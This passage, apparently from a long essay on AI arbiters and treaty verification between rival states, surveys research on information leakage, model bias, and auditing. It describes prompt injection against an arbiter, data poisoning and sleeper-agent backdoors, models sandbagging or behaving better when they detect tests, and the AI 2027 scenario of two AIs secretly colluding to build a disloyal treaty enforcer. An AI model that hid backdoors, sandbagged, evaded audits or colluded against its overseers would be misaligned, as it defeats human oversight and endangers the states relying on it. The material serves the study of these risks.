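The inspector's behaviour can also leak information. Response time can reveal the length of an answer, so Duddu and He made every response take the same time. An observer who could see which records a model opened could guess which ones mattered 63 per cent of the time. Duddu and He reduced this to 5 per cent by making the model read the whole archive in a fixed order for every question, but this becomes impractical beyond about 100,000 records. They did not study attacks on the hardware, and they assumed that all parties trust manufacturers such as Intel and Nvidia. Both companies are American, which would probably matter to China.

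### What a yes or no gives away

Even a perfectly sealed inspector reveals something each time it answers. A yes or no carries up to one bit of information, enough to halve a set of equally likely possibilities. Suppose B has hidden a mobile missile launcher in one of 1,024 tunnels. A asks whether it is in the first 512, and either answer leaves 512 tunnels. A second question leaves 256, and a tenth leaves one. By writing down the answers, A can locate the launcher even though the inspector has named no location and kept no record.

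B would never approve those questions, but a series of innocent-looking ones about fuel deliveries, road repairs and guard rotations might divide the tunnels just as well. In general, n yes-or-no answers can separate up to 2ⁿ possibilities. Each answer can reveal more when there are more possible answers. With the scale from 1 to 10 in Shumailov and colleagues' imagined machine, three answers could separate 1,000 possibilities. A refusal to answer a yes-or-no question counts as a third possible reply, so ten such questions can separate 59,049 possibilities.

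A yes-or-no answer reveals much less when it is expected. If the chance of "yes" is p, the average information in an answer is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits. When A is 99 per cent sure that B will pass a test, this comes to about 0.08 bits, so ten such answers reveal less than one bit on average. A treaty could therefore limit the number of questions and favour questions about tests that a compliant state would almost always pass. An inspector that retains no memory cannot track how much it has revealed, so the two governments would need a separate log of every question and answer.

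### Forged records and missing records

For secrets that a great power might try to steal, Harack suggests a secure neutral data centre that both sides oversee. Suppose B's missile factory records its output each day, and its computers produce a cryptographic commitment, a short code that fixes the record without revealing it. If A later makes an accusation, B takes the records to the centre, which checks them against the codes, runs the agreed test and releases the result. The check would expose any changes B made to the records after the accusation, but not false figures entered from the start.

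Even a perfect reasoner would learn little from records that can be forged well. Suppose state A puts the chance that state B is cheating at 20 per cent. An honest B would always have clean records, while a cheating B could forge clean ones nine times in ten. After reading clean records, an ideal arbiter starting from A's estimate should lower it only to 18 per cent. If a satellite that spots hidden missiles seven times in ten has also found nothing, the chance falls to about 6 per cent, so in this case the second source helps far more than the arbiter's reasoning does.

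A more intelligent arbiter might catch more forgeries by noticing that the steel deliveries do not match the electricity bills. But B could use its own AI to make them match, and if the forged file is identical to the one an honest state would have submitted, the arbiter will find nothing wrong with it. B might also hide instructions in its documents to make the arbiter's language model ignore the evidence, which is called prompt injection. "Advancing AI Negotiations" (2025), by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, describes a competition between AI negotiators in which prompt injection was one of the tactics.

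An attestation can prove that the model read exactly the file B submitted, but not that B submitted every file. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats checking declared activity and searching for undeclared activity as separate tasks. The paper is about AI development, but the distinction applies equally to missiles. If B has a second factory that doesn't appear in any record, the arbiter needs a satellite, a spy or a whistleblower to find it.

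Missing records can also harm a state that has complied. In 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed undeclared chemical and biological weapons without keeping full records, and United Nations inspectors could never fully confirm the destruction. The remaining doubts became part of the case for the 2003 invasion. A superintelligent inspector would have lacked those records too. It might have better estimated how likely it was that Iraq still had weapons, but governments would still have had to decide how much doubt to accept.

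### What inspectors could verify now

Harack and colleagues assess how well states could verify different agreements about AI. They make deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example that militaries will use AI for highly secret work and that treaties may have to cover that work.

| Example of an agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
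| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computations in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The last row matters most to an arbiter of military disputes. Weapons move around, and states closely guard details about them, so Harack and colleagues expect acceptable inspections to remain extremely hard to design. Baker and colleagues judge that, until much more research is done, states could probably circumvent monitoring built into or attached to AI chips. Interviews, whistleblower programmes and national intelligence need less preparation, although whistleblowing depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

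The simplest forms of private inspection already work. Harack describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic, in which the parties inspected code together and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation. He thinks existing sealed hardware is probably good enough for data of low or medium sensitivity, such as commercial models. For state secrets, he warns that "it might be foolhardy to bet against" the United States or China breaking it.

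In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) considered an AI inspector that works on sensitive data and releases only a harmless result. They rated its feasibility as medium and estimated that it would take one to four years to develop. They added that a model capable enough for the work might not be trustworthy, and they doubted that their mechanisms as a whole would hold up against superintelligent AI. This complicates the case for a superintelligent arbiter, because greater intelligence would help it read the evidence but make its conduct harder to guarantee. Restricting such a model to "YES" and "NO" would limit how much it could leak, but it could still lie.

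### Negotiating inside a sealed room

The same hardware could be used for bargaining, where a state like B may be unable to prove its strength without exposing its secret missile. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studies a commercial version of this problem. An inventor has to show an invention to get paid, but an investor who has seen it can use it without paying. In the proposed scheme, each side sends an AI agent into secure hardware, where the inventor's agent reveals everything. If the agents agree, the system releases the invention and the payment; otherwise, it deletes the whole session.

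In the model, an inventor who could earn 40 per cent of an invention's value alone would receive 70 per cent after a deal in the sealed room, and the investor would receive 30 per cent. Without the room, the inventor would show nothing and keep the 40 per cent. States could use the same arrangement. B's agent could show A's agent the design of a secret missile, and the system would release only the territorial split the agents agreed on. Since its agent must have had a reason to accept less, A would still learn that B had some hidden strength. That might be enough for peace, but A would not know what to build against it.

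Stephenson and colleagues accept that real hardware is imperfect, so they divide a secret among several providers, k of whom would have to collude to steal it. If p is the chance of detecting each colluder and C is the penalty, then by their formula a secret is safe if it is worth no more than k(1 − (1 − p)ᵏ)C/(1 − p)ᵏ. With three colluders and a 50% chance of detecting each, that limit is 21 times the penalty. This might be enough to protect an invention, but a government that ordered its own chip-makers to steal a military secret would hardly punish them, and without a penalty no secret of any value is safe under the formula.

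The agents also have to recognise when it is safe to disclose information. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) ran 2,000 trials in which ten language models answered an investor's question about an invention. They varied what they told each model about its surroundings, and another model scored how much each answer disclosed, from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.30 when the prompt described an ordinary, unprotected setting. It rose to 0.45 when the prompt claimed that the setting was secure, and to 0.47 when a security check also appeared to confirm the claim. When the check failed, it dropped to 0.09.

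Every model disclosed less after a failed check. After a successful one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 more than doubled its disclosure, but GPT-4o cut its own by about 70 per cent. In a negotiation between states, a rival could use a false assurance to get secrets from a trusting agent, and an over-cautious agent might withhold evidence that would have prevented a war. The checks were simulated, so the experiment measures how the models respond to claims about security, not how they behave in a secure room.

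Bottazzi and Park had earlier tried the sealed room in Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and may betray them. They expected the secure hardware to lead to more and stronger alliances, but the AI players formed fewer and weaker ones. The researchers suspect that the players did not understand that their conversations were protected.

### Drafting terms that both sides can accept

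After establishing the facts, an arbiter has to propose terms for a settlement. The best-known experiment on AI mediation used the "Habermas Machine", a Google DeepMind system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people can reach agreement through fair and open discussion. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues described the experiment in "AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation", published in *Science* in 2024.

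In small groups, the 5,734 participants discussed British political questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person wrote an opinion. One language model drafted several statements for the group, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system then held a simulated election among the drafts and showed the group the winner. The members wrote criticisms, and the system produced a revised statement.

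In a direct comparison, participants preferred the machine's statement to one by a human mediator 56 per cent of the time, and rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average after the discussion. Tessler and colleagues found that the successful statements incorporated the minority's criticisms without overriding the majority view. They replicated the main findings with a representative sample of the British population.

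A preference of 56 per cent is only modestly above an even split, and the human mediators were not professional diplomats. The method also suits two hostile states less well than a group of citizens. An election among drafts can identify one with broad support, but two governments with opposite rankings produce a tie. The Habermas Machine also did not check facts. It selected wording that people would endorse, and two governments can endorse the same vague sentence about a border while planning to put the fence in different places.

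An AI's main advantage in diplomacy would probably be speed. While mediating between Egypt and Israel at Camp David in 1978, President Jimmy Carter's team wrote about 23 drafts of a single text in 13 days. An AI could produce that many in minutes and predict each side's objections to every clause. But the United States also later supported the peace with large amounts of aid to both countries, which a drafting system could not have offered on its own authority.

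### Mediation and arbitration in practice

In "Robots in the Middle" (2024), Jinzhe Tan and colleagues asked language models and human annotators to mediate 50 written dispute scenarios. For each dispute, they chose a type of intervention, such as encouraging the parties to exchange information, and wrote a message to the parties. Evaluators who did not know which responses came from the models rated the models' choice of intervention as equal to or better than the humans' in 62 per cent of cases, and their message in 84 per cent. Because the disputes existed only on paper, the test could not show whether any of the messages would have settled one.

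In peace processes so far, AI has mostly helped mediators consult the public. In 2020, United Nations envoys used software from the company Remesh to consult hundreds of Yemenis and Libyans at a time and sort their written answers as they came in. This way, envoys can learn what ordinary people would accept, but the leaders of the armed factions still decide whether to stop fighting, and they may care little about the answers.

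Commercial arbitration has gone further. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties agree to have decided on documents alone. The system summarises each side's claims for the parties to confirm, then drafts a decision. A human arbitrator reviews the draft and issues the award. Construction disputes are a sensible place to start because, unlike disputes over hidden missiles, they are about money, the documents usually exist, and a court can enforce the result.

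Evidence on how well AI handles international law is mixed. Researchers anonymously entered AI-written pleadings in the 2025 Jessup competition, in which law students argue an imaginary case between states. The pleadings received average to superior scores, but the judges found them stronger in organisation and clarity than in legal analysis. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that language models could correctly describe how a lawyer should identify customary international law, the unwritten rules that arise from what states do and believe they are obliged to do. But when they asked the models how they had reached their own conclusions, the models turned out to have relied on a general search of the literature, including unsuitable sources. A government that lost a case would want to know whether the arbiter had followed the method described in its written reasons.

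### Parties who lie and have armies

States have more reason to misstate their views than the participants in the Habermas experiments did, because a system that searches for acceptable terms can reward exaggeration. Suppose A will accept no less than 0.5 of a disputed territory and B no less than 0.25. A mediator who believed both and split the difference would give A 0.625. If B falsely claims that it needs 0.45, A's share falls to 0.525 and B gains a tenth of the territory. If A also exaggerates and demands 0.6, the two claims add up to more than the whole territory, and the mediator would see no possible deal even though many exist. The bargaining models showed that a mediator can discourage such bluffs by sometimes letting talks fail, but none of these experiments tested whether an AI would do that when failure meant war.

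Refusal is also more dangerous when the parties are armed. A citizen who dislikes a group statement can decline to sign it, and a builder who dislikes an award can go to court, but a state can mobilise its army while the arbiter is still reading the evidence, or submit a long dispute to gain time for an attack. The arbiter also cannot always repair its mistakes. A builder who wrongly loses a case can later get the money back, but no payment can restore a destroyed city or bring back the people killed in it, and a state that disarms because of a false finding may not survive to appeal.

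A defender of AI arbitration can answer that human mediators fail at all of this too, and that governments that accept them should not demand perfection from an AI. Human mediators have believed liars, run out of time and seen signed agreements collapse. Mediators secured a peace agreement for Rwanda in August 1993, and the genocide began eight months later.

That reply is right about the standard but does not show that an AI would meet it. A fair test would compare human mediators who use AI with those who do not, in disputes where the parties have something to gain by lying. Replaying famous crises would prove little, because the models' training data includes how they ended. Disputes over fishing rights or river water would be better because they are real and recurring, and a bad proposal would not necessarily start a war. Using the same AI for every dispute would also create a risk, because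 a lie that worked once could work again until somebody noticed. Human mediators make different mistakes, so a government that deceives one learns little about how to deceive the next.

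## Whether the arbiter could be neutral, and how states could check

A state has little reason to take part in arbitration if it thinks the arbiter favours its rival. It may still take part if it only expects the rival to lie, since it can expose the lie or tell one of its own.

"Neutral" can mean several things. An arbiter might have no stake in which state wins. It might treat both states equally, applying the same rules to each, so that if they swapped positions in a case, the ruling would swap too. Or its rulings might affect both states equally, burdening neither much more than the other.

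An arbiter can easily have some of these properties without the others. A coin toss has no stake and treats both sides equally, but it gives one of them everything. The limit of 100 long-range missiles also treats A and B equally, but it weakens B more if B relies on missiles because it can't afford an air force. An arbiter could correct for this by allowing B 150 missiles, but A would then complain of unequal treatment.

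An AI has no homeland, but it might still have goals of its own, and its builders certainly do. A mediator's known bias can sometimes make its warnings more believable, but a state that has to obey an arbiter's ruling gains nothing if the arbiter favours its rival.

### Where to start drawing the border

In the earlier example, A and B both claim a territory worth 1. A treaty of 1890 gave A 80 per cent of it. B's army has held 70 per cent since the last war, during which many families who supported A fled. The arbiter has to choose a baseline, and each possible baseline gives A a different share. A prefers war to any share below 0.5, and B prefers war to any settlement that gives A more than 0.75.

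| Baseline | A's share | Who would rather fight? |
|---|---|---|
| Current possession | 0.30 | A |
| The treaty of 1890 | 0.80 | B |
| A vote of present residents, district by district | 0.45 | A |
| The same vote, including the families who fled | 0.60 | Neither |

An arbiter with no stake in the result could apply any of these rules honestly, but no rule is neutral in its effect, and the facts of the case do not determine which one to use. A can object that counting current possession rewards conquest, while B can object that relying on the treaty leaves out everyone born since 1890.

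An arbiter that cared only about peace would let the refugees vote, since that is the only baseline in the table that both states prefer to war. It would do so because of the balance of forces, not because the refugees' claim was just. If B bought enough tanks to cut A's chance of victory from 0.6 to 0.4, the peaceful range for A would fall to between 0.3 and 0.55. The refugees' vote would then lead to war, so the arbiter would switch to a vote of present residents, which would keep the peace and give B 15 per cent more of the territory.

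Human judges face the same choice. In 2002 the International Court of Justice awarded the Bakassi peninsula to Cameroon, relying mainly on a 1913 agreement between Britain and Germany. Most of the people living there regarded themselves as Nigerian. The court had no stake in the peninsula and applied established rules about colonial treaties, but a rule based on the residents' wishes would probably have favoured Nigeria.

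A superintelligent arbiter could work out the consequences of each baseline in great detail, but that would not settle which consequences ought to count. If A and B chose the baseline themselves before the hearing, they would really be negotiating the border, since both can calculate what each baseline would give them. They might find it easier to agree on a rule for all future disputes, when neither knows which of them the rule will favor.

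### Leanings in current models

Researchers can measure equal treatment, at least roughly. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues asked 19 language models to describe 3,991 political figures, without requesting an opinion, in up to all six official languages of the United Nations. In a separate conversation, they showed each model its own description and asked it to rate how the writer probably felt about the person, from very negative to very positive.

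American models answering in English were warmer towards Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. Chinese models answering in Chinese were mostly warmer towards Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. The same model also gave different assessments in different languages, so an arbiter might lean one way when reading A's submission and the other way when reading B's.

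A model's country explained only part of the differences. Buyl and colleagues also found clear differences between Google's and xAI's models, both American, and between Alibaba's and Baidu's, both Chinese. They could not identify the causes because most developers publish too little about how they build their models. They also declined to call any model biased because they consider neutrality itself a cultural and ideological idea. An arbiter's designers could therefore measure how much two models differ, but they would have no agreed standard for measuring how far either is from neutral.

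*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the data company Scale AI, is closer to an arbiter's subject matter. It uses 400 scenarios about military escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. In one, a state declares a border treaty void and its neighbour insists that the matter is closed. The model has to advise the first state either to accept the treaty or to move troops in quickly and bargain from there. The researchers filled in different countries, such as India and Pakistan or the United States and Mexico, to produce 66,473 questions, which they put to seven models.

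When the only options were to use force or not, three of the models recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time. No model did so for China, India or Russia. The model most likely to recommend American force was Qwen2 72B, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The pattern was largely the same when Jensen and colleagues looked only at scenarios that all five countries shared. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark*, presented in May 2026, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues added the Chinese model DeepSeek V3, which was among the more escalatory. Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds report in *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* that all eight models recommended more escalation to the United States, Britain and France than to China and Russia.

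It is hard to say whom this favours. Beijing could object that the models treat American force as more acceptable than Chinese force, and Washington could object that they have learned to treat America as the aggressor. The benchmark also has no correct answers, uses only English, and tests how a model advises one state, not how it judges between two. The models date from 2024, so the rankings are out of date. The finding that changing the country's name can change the advice is more durable.

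### How much is a life worth?

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a single scale of value could explain the choices that 23 models made between pairs of outcomes. Such a scale fitted larger models better. When the outcomes were numbers of lives in different countries, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny any such preference if asked directly. GPT-4o also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, which suggests that an AI without a homeland can still appear to have interests of its own.

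The researchers calculated the figure of ten rather than asking GPT-4o for it. They fitted a curve, U(N) = a ln N + b, to the value of N lives in each country, then calculated how many lives in one country equalled one life in another. If a is the same for both countries, this exchange rate is e raised to the power of (b₁ − b₂)/a, so a rate of ten needs a gap of only about 2.3a between the two curves. Because the rate grows exponentially with the gap, a small change in the model's choices can produce a large change in the rate.

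The method also forced the model to choose. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison with a neutral option, and GPT-4o then consistently valued lives equally, whatever the country. That is a strong objection to the claim of a deep national prejudice in the model, but it is less reassuring about an arbiter. An arbiter can often propose an equal split, but it has to choose when two ports need help and it has only one hospital ship to send. A hidden bias would matter most in such cases.

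*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, June 2026) poses a larger challenge to the idea that each model has one fixed set of values. The researchers gave five models more than 1.2 million choices, either as bare questions or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of the models' values stayed the same, but the exchange rates between outcomes shifted by a factor of 2.47 at the median. A shift of that size could turn a rate of ten into about four or about 25.

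Trhlik and colleagues also asked models subjective questions, such as which of 15 countries had better vibes or a more interesting culture. French, Chinese and American models all leaned towards poorer countries on these questions, so a model's lean does not simply follow its developer's nationality. This does not contradict the study of political figures, because a model can rate Kenya's culture highly and still describe dissidents as an American newspaper would. All five models leaned further towards rich countries when given only the bare question, which the researchers had labelled the neutral setting. The answers of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the five, changed the most with the setting. An inspector who tested an arbiter with exam questions might therefore learn little about how it leans when it drafts a ruling.

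Even a stable preference may not affect what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, measured the preferences of seven newer models, including which nationalities' lives they would rather save. The preferences were consistent enough to predict new choices with 94 per cent accuracy. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition in which a sponsor promised to fund a particular outcome if the entry won. If the models cared about these outcomes, they should have worked harder for the ones they preferred. Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake chose the entry written for the preferred one 51.2 per cent of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to try hard raised the figure to 76.8 per cent.

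This is good evidence that current models don't work harder for the countries they favour. It is weaker evidence about arbitration, because a judge's bias shows more in the verdict than in the quality of the writing. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work by Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences did match their advice about donations and the requests they refused. Giving advice is closer to an arbiter's work than translating from Chinese is.

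### Training a leaning out

Developers can change these leanings. Mazeika and colleagues used a language model to simulate a citizens' assembly of people drawn from United States census data. They then trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to choose as the assembly would. The small model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent, and its political bias visibly shrank.

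The method worked, but every simulated citizen was American. A and B would each want a say in who sat in the assembly, and if one country had ten times the other's population, they would first have to agree whether to allot seats by population or equally between the two states. Removing a bias from a model is also technically the same operation as adding one. Jensen and colleagues recommend that government institutions adjust models to their own policies, which is sensible for a ministry's assistant but is what a rival would fear in an arbiter.

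States could also use a panel of models from several countries, whose biases might cancel out, but only if they differed. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' values became more alike as their capabilities grew, perhaps because developers train them on much of the same text. A panel might then agree unanimously because its models shared a bias, and the agreement would look like proof of fairness.

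### Testing by swapping the names

An AI should be much easier than a human judge to test for bias between states. Testers can give it a dispute, swap the two states' names throughout the file, and see whether the ruling changes sides. They can repeat this thousands of times with slightly different facts, erasing its memory after each hearing. If an arbiter favoured one state in 52 per cent of evenly balanced cases, testers would need about 4,900 independent cases to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the bias at the usual level of statistical significance, which is more than any human judge would agree to hear.

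The name-swapping test works best on invented disputes. In a real one, the geography, weapons and history would reveal which state was which, so swapping the names would produce nonsense. The test also cannot show whether the rules are fair, since an arbiter that always ruled for the state in possession would pass it.

A deliberately hidden bias would be much harder to catch than a general one. If the builder had trained the arbiter to favour A only when a rare phrase appears in the file, and one case in a million contained that phrase, ten thousand random tests would have about a 1 per cent chance of exposing the bias. Models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave better when they do, so good conduct in a mock trial is weaker evidence than it looks. It will be harder to build a mock trial that the arbiter cannot distinguish from a real one as the arbiter becomes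 more capable.

### Building the arbiter together

If testing the finished system isn't enough, each state will want to know who built it and how. A private developer would not reassure them. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers consistently treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a commercial laboratory, as an extension of American state power.

A and B could instead build the arbiter together. They would agree on its training texts and a written specification of how it should behave, and engineers from both countries would watch every step. Scher and Thiergart suggest that states might design AI systems to follow agreed principles, such as refusing to violate international agreements. They think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of serious research but may be extremely difficult for more advanced ones.

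Inspectors with open access to the training data would find crude favouritism, such as a library containing only A's histories of the border, but they might miss sabotage. In 2025 Alexandra Souly and colleagues found that about 250 planted documents were enough to make language models produce gibberish whenever they were given a chosen phrase, and that the number hardly changed as the models grew from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Making an arbiter favour one state is subtler and may take more documents. But A's inspectors would still have to find something like a few hundred documents, written by B to look ordinary, among many millions.

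Later training might not remove the damage. In "Sleeper Agents" (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived the usual safety training. When the researchers trained a model against examples of its own bad behaviour, it became better at recognising the trigger and hiding the behaviour when the trigger was absent.

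Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" (2022) that, under standard assumptions in cryptography, a builder can hide a trigger in a model that no practical amount of questioning will find. For some simple kinds of model, even an inspector who reads all the weights and the training data will miss it. This stronger result does not cover modern language models. It also depends on the builder secretly controlling the random numbers used in training, so A and B could block this method by generating the numbers together.

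Both states would also want proof that the training had followed the plan. For a different purpose, Scher and Thiergart describe a check in which inspectors re-run parts of a declared computing job and compare the results with the records. A and B could check the arbiter's training this way, but the inspectors would need a data centre that both governments trusted, which they call "a tall order".

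Joint construction also has a political drawback, because engineers who help to build a superintelligent arbiter learn how to build a superintelligence. If A is ahead, working together would reveal A's most valuable secrets to B, so A might prefer to build the arbiter alone and invite B to inspect it afterwards.

### What auditors have found

Inspecting a finished model means examining its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training, which nobody can read like a legal code. But researchers can identify some of the concepts a model uses and search its training data for suspicious patterns, and they have tested whether these methods would expose a hidden aim.

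In "Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives" (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it predicted would score highly with the automated systems that grade answers in training. It predicted, for example, that these systems would give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, so it added chocolate even where it didn't belong. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this aim. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that had its weights and training data succeeded, and the team that could only chat with it failed.

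For rival states, the difference in access is the most useful part of the result. A government gives its rival very little assurance if it only lets the rival chat with the arbiter and promises that it is neutral. But the exercise was easier than a real audit would be, because the researchers had put documents describing biases the scoring systems supposedly had into the training data, and some auditors found them. A state that wanted to corrupt an arbiter would try not to leave such documents in the data.

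Later exercises had mixed results. Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported in July 2025 that an AI auditor working alone uncovered the same model's hidden aim in 13 per cent of attempts, and that pooling many investigations raised this to 42 per cent. In "Auditing Games for Sandbagging" (2025), Jordan Taylor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute gave auditors five models, some of which deliberately underperformed. The auditors could not reliably tell which ones. Talking to the models failed because those that underperformed convincingly imitated weaker models, and methods that examined the models' internal workings raised false alarms.

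False alarms would be a serious problem between states. If A's auditors announced that the arbiter was secretly loyal to B, A might have to reveal its best inspection methods to prove the claim, and might prefer to withdraw instead. A state that expected to lose its case could also invent a defect to escape the ruling. The two states would need to agree beforehand on what counts as proof, and probably on a fallback arbiter.

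All these auditors knew that someone might have planted a problem, and the people who planted it knew what it was. Nobody has run the exercise on a system that was more intelligent than its auditors and had acquired its aim by accident. Auditing methods have improved along with the models, but a clean result would still show only that those auditors had found nothing with the tools they used.

### Consensus-1

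*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three other writers, gives the best-known depiction of two rivals sharing a superintelligent enforcer. In one of its two endings, neither country slows down, and the enforcer helps bring about a fatal outcome. An American company's AI develops its own aims. Researchers see warning signs, but the people in charge carry on because they fear losing their lead over China. The AI then designs a more capable successor that is loyal to it rather than to them. China's best AI also has its own aims.

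Both countries stockpile new weapons, and war looks close. The two AIs then help arrange a peace. Each government will retire its own AI in favour of a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, built to enforce the treaty. Both sides will replace their chips at the same time with tamper-evident ones that can run only Consensus-1. The public celebrates. But the two AIs have secretly made their own bargain, and Consensus-1 enforces that instead. In 2030 it kills nearly all humans with biological weapons.

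The arrangement has most of the safeguards a careful diplomat would request. Both sides took part in the design, both run the same program, and neither can secretly go back to its old system. The difficulty for the governments is the limit on what their own people could confirm.

| What a government would want to know | Could its own experts check? |
|---|---|
| Has the rival retired its old chips? | Largely, by counting and inspecting them |
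| Do all the new chips run the same program? | Probably, if the seals and digital fingerprints hold |
| Does Consensus-1 favour the other country? | Only in part, by testing it on sample disputes |
| What will it do when nobody can stop it? | No |
| Are the AI advisers who vouch for it honest? | No |

Joint construction normally protects each side because rival American and Chinese engineers check each other's work for tricks. In the scenario, the only builders clever enough to understand the design had a common interest against both governments. Consensus-1 might well have passed every test for national bias, since it never favoured either country.

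Critics dispute much of the scenario. A physicist who writes as "titotal" argued in 2025 that the forecasting model behind its early dates had little empirical or theoretical support. The dates matter less to the question of an arbiter than what happens once such systems exist. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected in "My Response to AI 2027" (2025) that the scenario lets the leading AI's ability to attack grow enormously while everyone else's defences barely improve. If he is right, humans with good defensive technology might survive or deter a treacherous enforcer.

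The most important assumption for an arbiter is that two AIs from hostile countries could find each other, bargain in secret and trust a common agent to keep the deal. They would face the same commitment problem as A and B, so they need Consensus-1 too. The scenario supposes that they can verify its design although humans cannot. That is possible if they are far more intelligent than humans, but nobody has shown it. The finding that capable models' values converge slightly supports the assumption that the two AIs would cooperate, but two systems can rank outcomes alike without being willing to conspire.

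The scenario also assumes that training produces secretly disloyal AI on both sides. If either country's AI had been loyal, it could have exposed the plot. In the other ending, the American company heeds the warning and rebuilds its AI so that humans can supervise it. Humanity survives, but a small group of people controls the system.

Even if A and B do not believe the story's forecast, it suggests two precautions. Neither should accept a successor solely on the assurances of the AI that designed it, and each should keep some checkers that are not descended from the AIs that build the arbiter, even if those checkers are weaker. A weaker checker can still detect some forms of cheating, but it would not be able to check the design of a sufficiently intelligent arbiter.

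## Making agreements binding without a world ruler

Two rivals that reject a shared ruler may still want to rely on each other's promises. Suppose A has a large lead in AI and expects to have overwhelming power over B within a few years. B is considering an attack while it still has a chance, so A promises never to threaten B's survival. Patell and Guest study this promise with the United States as A. The promise raises the same commitment problem as A's promise in the earlier territorial dispute.

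### Why a promise is not enough

B still worries that penalties may lose their force once A is stronger, and that A's leaders may change. Patell and Guest call these the power-shift and type-shift problems, and add that power may make the existing leaders more aggressive.

In the model, A is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. A restrained A gains nothing by dominating B. B hears A's promise and decides whether to attack. If B waits, A becomes dominant and then decides whether to keep its word. An aggressive A will keep it only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain from domination. With a penalty that large, both kinds of A would make the promise, so B would learn nothing about A's intentions from it, but B would still be safe.

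A could also try to prove its sincerity by spending money, either on one expensive gesture or in fixed yearly payments. This fails in the model because an aggressive A gains more than a restrained one from avoiding B's attack, so it would be willing to spend just as much. Once A is dominant, it bears these costs whether or not it keeps its promise, so they give it no reason to hold back.

The penalty therefore has to depend on what A does. Public shame does, but A's voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an enemy, and other countries might have no way to punish a dominant A. Patell and Guest suggest strengthening the domestic check by giving Congress more say over a first strike. This would need careful wording. A bill introduced in 2014 defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was likely to last,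 more than a week. An attack that machines finished in an afternoon might meet neither condition.

In the model, B can also tolerate some doubt about A's restraint. Suppose B would lose 20 from war now and 100 from being dominated. If A is certain to become dominant, B will wait only if the chance that a restrained A turns aggressive is at most 20 per cent. If B thought A had only a one in four chance of becoming dominant, it could wait even if A were 80 per cent likely to turn aggressive. Several imperfect safeguards might therefore be enough together, and they might only have to last until B catches up.

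### Treaty bots

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse suggest two stronger ways to bind countries to an agreement. Two countries could verifiably bind their automated armies to a treaty, or set up a treaty bot, a third-party AI that enforces an agreement in a way both can verify. MacAskill and Moorhouse do not specify what powers the bot would have.

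To make A's promise binding, the two states would give the bot the agreed text, a supply of evidence about A's conduct and some means of punishment, such as control over money that A has set aside. The promise would bind A as long as A could not alter the bot alone. A could still escape by hiding its preparations from the bot's sensors or by attacking the bot. Choosing the punishment is also difficult. If A were dominant, it could ignore a bot that only held money, but a bot that could defeat A would effectively be an enforcing arbiter, although with authority over only one agreement.

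Such a treaty might last indefinitely even if both sides came to regret it, so MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss treaty bots among the technologies that could cause lock-in. Suppose the treaty also limits A's missile defences, and a third country, C, later threatens both A and B. The bot would still punish A for exceeding the limit. A clause letting A and B jointly dissolve the bot would avoid this, but a dominant A might then force B to agree.

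### AI agents that obey a treaty

Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025), in *Treaty-Following AI*, propose to bind a state's own AI agents to its treaties instead of creating a third party. A government that wants to break a treaty today needs help from officials, who might refuse, tell a journalist or fear prosecution. AI agents that were simply loyal would do none of these things. In experiments Maas and Olasunkanmi cite, machines complied with people's requests to cheat much more often than other people did.

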